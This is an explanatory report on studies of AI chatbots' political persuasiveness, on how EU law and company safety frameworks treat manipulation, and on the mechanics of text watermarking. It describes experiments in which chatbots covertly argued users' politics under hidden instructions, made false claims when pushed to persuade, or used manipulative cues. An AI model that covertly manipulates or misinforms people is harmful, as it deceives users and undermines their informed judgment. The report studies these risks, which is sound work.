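The second experiment, in November 2025, compared models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude models also came first in the earlier experiment. The gap between Claude and Grok is probably real, at least on the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise. The smaller gaps could be due to chance.

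Chen, Kalla and Le also reused the instruction to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked well in the 2025 UK study, but it had no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with this prompt in the first experiment, so GPT-5's drop is probably not due to chance. These results weaken the case that using more facts generally makes models more persuasive. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with this prompt, which earlier research favoured, would have underestimated its persuasive power by almost half.

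### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 UK study often made them less truthful. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under most prompts, but only 62% were when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

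David Rand, a senior author on both the UK study and the election experiments, told Science News that a model asked for endless facts eventually runs out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). By this explanation, false claims result from producing more claims and do not themselves make the model persuasive. One part of the UK study supports this. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

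A developer could therefore make a model more accurate without necessarily making it less persuasive. In the later trials against expert humans, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness seems to depend on how companies train and prompt their models.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. The instruction would presumably do less to restrain a chatbot arguing about taxes or immigration,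 where each side has true facts to choose from. Rand told Waldron that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they chose.

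Of the 3,160 participants, 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, but the researchers assigned 632 of them to finish with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation was part of the final survey, which about four in five of the 632 took.

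The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the vote could be zero. A more precise three-question measure detected a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

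The covert effect was smaller partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40% of the group still hadn't seen a mention. Rarity can't explain the whole gap, because adjusting for exposure only doubled the covert effect, to about a fifth of the open one.

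When the chatbot covertly raised basic income, it also typically devoted far fewer words to the subject, 54 compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing mattered too, because participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention. Among participants whose chats had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before they gave their views, the covert effect was almost three times as large as in the whole group. That comparison is only suggestive, because recent openings were not randomly assigned.

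A side experiment suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the user has come to discuss the subject. Before the main treatment began, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot, which was told to present it favourably to some of them and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot may therefore sway voters more when they ask it about an election than when they ask about something unrelated, such as a recipe.

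Participants rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. A company that argued harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their design could overstate or understate how persuasive AI models are. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they didn't train the models to be more persuasive, and a company could slant its models' answers on many subjects at once.

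### Do paid conversations overstate the danger?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure". People in ordinary life can ignore a political chatbot, so the effect on paid participants may be a poor guide to the effect on the public. Simon (2026) also warns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of the technology working outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to it.

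The participants were less captive than this objection implies. In the 2025 UK study, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They also weren't just saying what researchers wanted to hear, since some of the effects lasted for months and people gave away real money. Tadepalli's argument from silence is also weak, because campaigns have little reason to publish what works and a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result.

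But these replies show only that people change their minds once they are in a conversation. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of campaign costs distinguished "receiving" a message from "accepting" it. The evidence on receiving is much less alarming. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just over a month before the midterms. Only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and under 6% touched on politics or social issues. The people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

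The effects also fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 UK study retained 36–42% of the original shift. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a month, according to News Central TV. In the trials against expert humans, AI's effect had mostly faded by the later follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up after finding such a small covert effect, so there is no comparable figure for the 21-point shift on basic income.

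The fading of persuasive effects offers little protection in the last days of a campaign, because the effects need to last only until people vote. Repeated conversations might counteract the fading, but Hackenburg and colleagues list their effect as a question for future research.

How well these experiments apply to a real threat depends on who runs the chatbot. A general assistant with a hidden political instruction resembles the one in the covert experiment, and would probably have little effect unless users brought up the subject themselves. The texting chatbots that campaigns tried in 2026 are closer to those in the openly persuasive trials, at least once a voter replies. Their influence depends heavily on how many voters reply and how long they keep talking.

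## Who has to test models for persuasion, and what follows from a bad result?

No law expressly requires a developer to run a persuasion trial. The European Union comes closest. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, and its code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of them. US state laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, leave persuasion out. Otherwise, testing depends on companies' own safety frameworks, which differ on whether to include persuasion.

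### The EU's duty to assess systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have been binding since August 2025, but the Act does not list persuasion among the things to test.

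The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details in a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can refuse to sign, but it must then show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that the chapter singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This would cover a model that could help a campaign mislead an electorate, but not a chatbot that tricks one shopper.

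For a company that has signed, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Treat harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, and write scenarios of how it could happen, such as a party using the model to text undecided voters.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using model tests and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this cycle must continue until every identified risk is acceptable.
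5. Send a report on the risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting the model on the market. The law firm BCLP adds that signatories must also report serious incidents.
6. Keep watching after release. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysing how people use a model can be part of this monitoring.

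A bad result therefore doesn't automatically block a release. The provider sets its own standard for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can challenge it. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined any model provider so far.

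### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation has applied to AI systems of any size since February 2025. A system breaks the ban only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. A companion rule bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

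A campaign chatbot that lied about the date of the election could well break the ban, although a regulator would still have to prove that losing the chance to vote is a significant harm. The ban targets unfair methods, so a high score for persuasiveness does not in itself break it.

The ban doesn't prescribe a test either. But Uuk reports that the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, in guidance on AI agents, noted that the prohibitions may require safeguards during design and development. A developer that had never checked its model's conversations for manipulative tactics would struggle to show that it had built such safeguards.

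### What US state laws leave out

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on their assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The list doesn't include persuasion, and an influence operation that moved an election by one point probably wouldn't qualify, because its harm is spread over many conversations and is mostly neither physical nor financial. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets mass casualties and billion-dollar losses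 and doesn't name persuasion.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Of the large developers, Google DeepMind has the most detailed policy on manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially". Google introduced the level in September 2025 and still called it exploratory in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

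Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the level, but it would first have to develop and test safeguards and have an internal body approve a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no tracked level, so a model capable of only moderate damage would not trigger anything under this part of the framework.

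Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows most clearly how the threshold is used. In a trial with 610 people in the UK, the model did better than flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the early-warning "alert threshold".

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. This did not put the model over Google's threshold, which is based mainly on efficacy. Because the threshold concerns outcome harm, a model could become steadily more manipulative without crossing it. Google promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards.

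Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and they include independent external testing. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse covers only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion, and its partial return

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped it. To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

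- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability in a way that closely tracks that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not possible in the same form with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nothing can be done to remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. Severity is the most likely, since few persuasion scenarios would plausibly cause thousands of deaths. The last criterion is more debatable, because most opinion changes measured in experiments fade within months, but a country can't easily rerun an election.

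OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, while Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought that removing persuasion was right.

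Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was planning only for the kind of persuasion seen today, whose harms are ordinary and reversible. He pointed to the top risk level in the old framework, which described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. Society might have no time to adapt to such a model. OpenAI could have met this objection without restoring a release threshold by adding persuasion to the new framework's second list, which covers risks that need more research. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to that list but left persuasion off it.

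OpenAI addressed manipulation again in 2026, when it had to explain how it complied with new rules in California and the EU. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as a systemic risk that includes influence operations and election interference. The other three risks each have three tiers of increasing danger, but manipulation has none. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

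OpenAI's approach is in tension with the EU Code, which the company has endorsed. The Code singles out four risks that signatories must always assess, including manipulation, and calls for measurable risk tiers for each. The AI Office could accept OpenAI's approach as the best available in a young field, or treat it as a gap the company must close.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places harmful manipulation beside CBRN weapons and cybersecurity in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and Meta had no persuasion threshold in the versions of their policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, however, so it must assess manipulation for the European market whatever its own policy covers. Meta refused to sign in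 July 2025. It still has to comply with Article 55, but it has not promised to treat manipulation as one of the risks.

### Where would the line go?

A release threshold works best when danger rises sharply at some point. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent. AI models have already passed one possible threshold, the ability of the best human persuaders, at least in paid text conversations with strangers. They are still far below another, OpenAI's old top level, since about half of the people who opposed a policy in those trials still did not support it after talking with AI. Nothing between these two levels marks the point where serious harm begins.

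The harm also depends on facts that a developer can't test, such as how many voters will talk with the chatbot. Suppose a candidate is 20,000 votes behind. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so the campaign needs about 10,000 voters to switch. If one in 25 people switches after talking with a chatbot, roughly the rate in the American election experiment, that takes 250,000 conversations with the other side's supporters. If 20% of the people it texts have a full conversation, the campaign has to text 1.25 million people. If fewer than 1% do, as with the Meta ads described earlier, it has to reach more than 25 million. The model is equally persuasive in both cases, but only the first is a realistic plan for a statewide race.

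Persuasive ability is also hard to separate from usefulness, as the chatbots for smokers show. An AI safety researcher told Fortune anonymously that persuasion is more ambiguous than weapons risks and hard to evaluate before release. The researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches its manipulation level, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

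These are good reasons to doubt a single pass mark, but weaker reasons not to test. Before release, only the developer has routine access to the model, including versions without safeguards that show what a determined abuser could do with it. Terms of service restrain only the customers who obey them. Monitoring can reveal that a campaign is sending slanted messages, but not how many voters changed their minds. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't recall them if a later study finds a problem.

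The cost is also modest for a large company. The earlier estimate for comparing two models was about £78,000 in payments to participants. A developer could publish the result and use it to decide which safeguards the model needs, without letting any one score block its release.

### What a developer can do about a bad result

The right response to a bad result depends on what went wrong. If a model agrees to argue for terrorism or torture, the developer can train it to refuse. This can work well. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected almost all such requests. But refusal training is a poor fit for ordinary politics, where the same request might come from a student preparing for a debate or a campaign planning to text a million people. It also offers little protection once someone can retrain the model.

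A developer can limit political persuasion by restricting who uses the model and for what. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying, which means it does not have to decide whether each message is fair. But the ban also rules out honest campaigning, and the company has to find the customers who break it. To help find them, it can monitor for patterns across many conversations, such as one account sending the same argument to thousands of people. Monitoring works only on the developer's own servers, and it requires the company to examine political conversations that users may expect to be private.

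A developer can also delay or limit a release. In February 2025, OpenAI made the model behind its deep research tool available in ChatGPT but withheld it from outside developers while the company reconsidered how to assess persuasion. This reduced the risk that someone would build a mass-messaging service on the model.

Competition makes it harder to keep delaying a release. Google DeepMind's framework allows reviewers to consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case one more release may add little risk. This argument is especially easy to make about persuasion because several companies already have highly persuasive models, so each could point to the others. Uuk reports that the AI Office discussed such "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories in July 2026 and insisted that companies could use them only in exceptional circumstances,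 with evidence and procedural safeguards.

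## How does a watermark get into text?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, and many common words are a single token. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which might continue with "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The sampler generates a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "grey" if the number is below 0.6 and "overcast" otherwise. This random choice is why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

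A text watermark changes how each token is drawn. The company chooses a secret key, and at each position its software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. This function always gives the same result for the same input, but its results look random to anyone without the key. In most current methods, the result replaces some or all of the randomness in the draw. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation for a piece of text and check whether its words fit the results better than they would by chance. The basic check doesn't require the prompt or the model.

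*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a paper from the French AI company Mistral, compares watermarking to generating heads and tails from a secret number instead of tossing a coin. The sequence looks fair, but someone who knows the number can reproduce it. A real coin has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 given flips, so a match that long is good evidence that the sequence came from the secret number.

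### Green lists

The easiest method to understand is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. Before the sampler draws, the software makes green tokens more likely by adding a fixed amount to their raw scores, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the chance of "overcast" rises from 40% to 64%. The lists change from position to position, so no word is always green.

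The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance, the test score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

The top of the fraction is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. In a passage of 200 tokens with g = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 passages.

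That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the exact binomial probability, which is about 1 in 75,000 for this passage. It also counts each combination of a token and its context only once. Otherwise a phrase repeated ten times would count as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though the key produces the same result every time.

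A green list has the drawback of distorting the model's probabilities, even on average. There are four equally likely ways to place the two weather words on the lists. "Overcast" has a 64% chance if it alone is green, 20% if only "grey" is green, and 40% in the two cases where both are on the same list. The average is 41%, slightly above the model's original 40%. The relative change is larger for less likely words. For example, a word with a 10% chance against a single alternative rises to nearly 12% on average. A stronger push towards green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but increases the distortion.

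### Aaronson's Gumbel method

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, proposed a method in 2022 that avoids this distortion. The pseudorandom function assigns each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, which appears in an equivalent version of the formula.

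Suppose the key gives "grey" an r of 0.5 and "overcast" an r of 0.7. "Grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the sampler picks "overcast". A likely word can get the top score with a modest r, but an unlikely one needs an r very close to 1. Anthropic gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure synonym for cloudy that Claude would almost never use here. With a probability of 0.001, it would need an r above 0.999 to outscore "overcast".

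The exponent 1/p keeps word frequencies unchanged. Before anyone picks a key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a word's score is below any value x with probability x^p. "Overcast" scores close to x with a probability density of 0.4 × x^(−0.6), and "grey" scores lower than x with probability x^0.6. The product of the two is 0.4 for every x, and adding it up over x from 0 to 1 shows that "overcast" is chosen exactly 40% of the time. The powers of x cancel in the same way for a whole vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to 1. Methods that keep word frequencies unchanged are called unbiased or distortion-free.

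To check a text, the detector calculates r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r). *TextSeal*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues, explains how to interpret the total. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In watermarked text, the winning tokens tend to have a high r, so they add more. "Overcast" adds −ln(0.3), or 1.20. Where the model is evenly split between two words, the winner adds 1.5 on average, so 200 such choices would give a total of about 300, far above what chance would plausibly produce.

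Where the model is certain of the next token, the key has no influence, and the token adds 1 on average, just as in unmarked text. Entropy measures how much freedom the model has, and low entropy leaves little room for any of these watermarks. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia". Computer code is also difficult because the next token is often nearly fixed, as Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*. They found that one token had a probability above 0.5 in over 90% of a model's draws. Real text therefore has a much weaker signal than 200 even choices would give.

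With the Gumbel method, the same prompt and key always produce the same text, because the key replaces all the randomness in the draw. Someone who asks a chatbot for another version of a campaign slogan would get the first one again. The model can also get stuck in a loop. If the last few tokens repeat, so do the values of r, which makes the model likely to choose the same next token as before.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

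Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in Nature in 2024, keeps some of the usual randomness by choosing each token through a tournament. The sampler first draws several candidates in the usual way, sometimes drawing the same token more than once, and then pairs them off. For each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token a value, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest version. The token with the higher value in each pair advances, and the sampler breaks ties at random.

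Suppose the sampler draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "grey", and in the first round "overcast" has a value of 1 and "grey" has 0. "Overcast" wins the first pair, and "grey" wins the second because both words in that pair are "grey". If the words keep the same values in the second round, "overcast" wins the final and the sampler writes it. Real tournaments have more rounds. The simplest detector averages the values of the words in the text. The average should be about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in watermarked text.

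This method is also unbiased. The key assigns values without regard to meaning or probability, so averaged over all possible keys, each of the four candidates is equally likely to win. The sampler drew those candidates according to the model's probabilities, so the winner follows those probabilities too. The same prompt can still produce different answers because the candidates can differ each time.

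Google DeepMind tested the method by using a watermarked model to answer some of Gemini users' requests. According to Anthropic, the watermarked and unmarked models received thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at rates that did not differ significantly. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers saw no difference in quality. Ratings like these would reveal a watermark that made answers noticeably worse, but an occasional slightly weaker word could easily go undetected.

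Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Anthropic reports that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens, so it doesn't make the model more expensive to run.

### Variety, weak signals and speed

Three other schemes from 2026 build on or borrow from the Gumbel method, and all are designed to restore the variety it loses.

OpenAI's textGrain limits how far the key can influence each choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how it works:

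1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers. The table has one row for each block and several columns.
2. They also select one of the columns at random.
3. The software shifts probability towards blocks with high numbers in that column. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability the model gave it. The shift also has to stay within an "entropy budget", a set fraction of the model's freedom of choice at that position.
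4. The sampler draws a block using the shifted probabilities, then a token within the block in the usual way.

Suppose there are only two columns, and "grey" and "overcast" each have their own block. "Overcast" has the higher number in column 1 and the lower number in column 2. The chance that the model writes "overcast" then depends on the column and the budget.

| Entropy budget | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average |
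|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 13% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 63% or more | 80% | 0% | 40% |

With a budget of 13%, the key makes one word or the other more likely but never determines the choice, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The detector looks up the number for each token's block and column, rescales it to between 0 and 1, applies the same logarithm as the Gumbel method and adds up the results.

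The drawback of textGrain is that its watermark is harder to detect when the model is nearly certain of its words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, proved how the detection limit changes as texts become very long. In an unedited text of n tokens, the model's uncertainty about its top choice has to be greater than roughly 1/√n for textGrain, but only 1/n for the Gumbel method. At 10,000 tokens, those thresholds are roughly 1% and 0.01%. The comparison assumes the best possible detector for each scheme, and the Gumbel method loses its advantage if the detector simply adds up scores. textGrain's higher threshold comes from its small, fixed number of columns, and adding more would take more computing for every token. The researchers also showed that the entropy budget does not cause the loss.

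Meta's TextSeal restores variety with a second key. At each position, the software picks one of the two keys at random and then applies the Gumbel rule. Where the keys would produce different tokens, either token can appear, so ten such positions allow about a thousand versions of the text. The detector doesn't know which key produced which token, so it scores each token under both and combines the scores, which weakens the signal somewhat.

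TextSeal recovers some of this loss by giving more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. A smaller model estimates the entropy at each position in the text, and the weights range from 0.1 at the lowest-entropy position to 1 at the highest. In the weather sentence, "overcast" would count for much more than "was". Sander and colleagues also found that a model trained on TextSeal's output inherits a detectable trace of the watermark. A developer could use this trace to check whether a rival had trained a model on its chatbot's answers without permission.

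Speculative decoding, which many companies use to speed up their models, also makes watermarking harder. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and replaces any it rejects. The detector has only the finished text, which doesn't show which model produced each token. He et al. (2026), in *Improving the Trade-Off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, describe a conflict between a strong watermark and the speed of speculative decoding. They propose also using pseudorandom numbers to decide whether to accept each draft token. TextSeal instead uses the first key for the draft model's tokens and the second key for the replacements. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal adds at most 0.3% to sampling time and is three times as fast as SynthID-Text.

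Mistral's Keyrings, published on December 2, 2026, also works with speculative decoding. It groups its keys into several sets and uses one hidden set for each request. Someone who repeats a prompt will usually get a different set, and so a different answer, while every draw still follows the Gumbel rule. The software can optionally mix private random noise into the keyed numbers, which adds variety but slightly weakens the signal. Mistral proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

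Each company's tests favour its own scheme. Meta reports that TextSeal beats SynthID-Text, and Mistral reports that Keyrings beats SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company gave no figures for the comparison. The rankings also depend on how much variety a tester will give up, since all these schemes can trade variety for a stronger signal.

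### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement that it would watermark Claude's text provoked a public argument in August 2026. The technology writer John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objected that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a model to choose "the very best, most precise words at every single decision point". He accepts that speed and cost limit how good the words can be, because he benefits from a fast, cheap answer, but he sees no benefit to himself from a watermark.

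SynthID-Text is unbiased. If Claude would write "grey" in 60% of cases without the watermark, it would also do so in 60% of cases with it, averaged over keys. Gruber described the technique as a small push towards words on a green list. He would have a strong case if Anthropic used a green list, because those words would then appear more often than the model's probabilities call for.

Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It compares Claude to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows the digits could later recognise that the moves came from them. Uuk reports that experts also rejected claims that watermarking degrades AI writing.

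The Monopoly comparison holds on average, because an unbiased watermark has no tendency to choose worse words, but the watermark still affects the text that a given person receives. A player who lands on an opponent's hotel because the next digit was a 6 might have missed it with a real die. In the same way, the key may lead the model to write "overcast" in a report where ordinary chance would have produced "grey". If "grey" was the better word, the watermark has made that report slightly worse. In another text, it will improve the wording by the same accident.

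A provider normally picks one key and uses it for everything, as Dao and colleagues point out in their work on false alarms, so the average over keys also doesn't describe what a company actually does. With one fixed key, the Gumbel method picks the same next word whenever the preceding few tokens and the model's probabilities are the same. A stock opening such as "The weather today was" could therefore be permanently biased towards one continuation. These biases differ between contexts, so they mostly cancel out over a long and varied text, but someone who generated thousands of weather reports could notice one.

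Even the average guarantee can hold for each token but fail for a whole answer, a distinction Sander and colleagues make. If the same short run of tokens appears twice in an answer, the key produces the same numbers both times, so the two choices of next token are no longer independent. A sampler can prevent this by returning to ordinary random sampling whenever a run repeats. TextSeal has a second key to use for the second occurrence, so it doesn't need to do this until the third. Sander and colleagues left this protection out of their main tests because repeats are rare when the run is at least three tokens long.

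Gruber's demand for the best word at every point is an objection to random sampling, with or without a watermark. An unmarked model that gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4 will write "overcast" 40% of the time. To get the most likely word every time, a user would have to turn the randomness off. The Gumbel method would then produce the same text as an unmarked model, with no watermark to detect. The most likely word isn't always the best one, and companies usually leave some randomness in because it makes the writing more varied.

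The limited published tests, including the Gemini trial, support Anthropic's side. Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 side-by-side human comparisons in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality. TextSeal also preserved the model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Mistral found no significant difference on its own tests of quality and agents' performance. All this evidence comes from companies that developed or adopted a watermark, though the mathematics gives an independent reason to expect the result.

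However, these tests are not well suited to Gruber's complaint. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, notes that many of the replies to him were about how anyone could define or measure quality. Benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is correct, and a casual reader may not care whether a character leaped or jumped. A more suitable test would ask professional editors to judge many marked and unmarked versions of the same passage without knowing which were which. It would also need to use the company's actual key, since averaging over many keys could hide a bias in that one.

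## How reliably can a text watermark be detected?

Watermark detectors identify most unedited, watermarked passages of ordinary prose that run to a few hundred words. They do much worse on short passages, mathematics, computer code and reworded text. A detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

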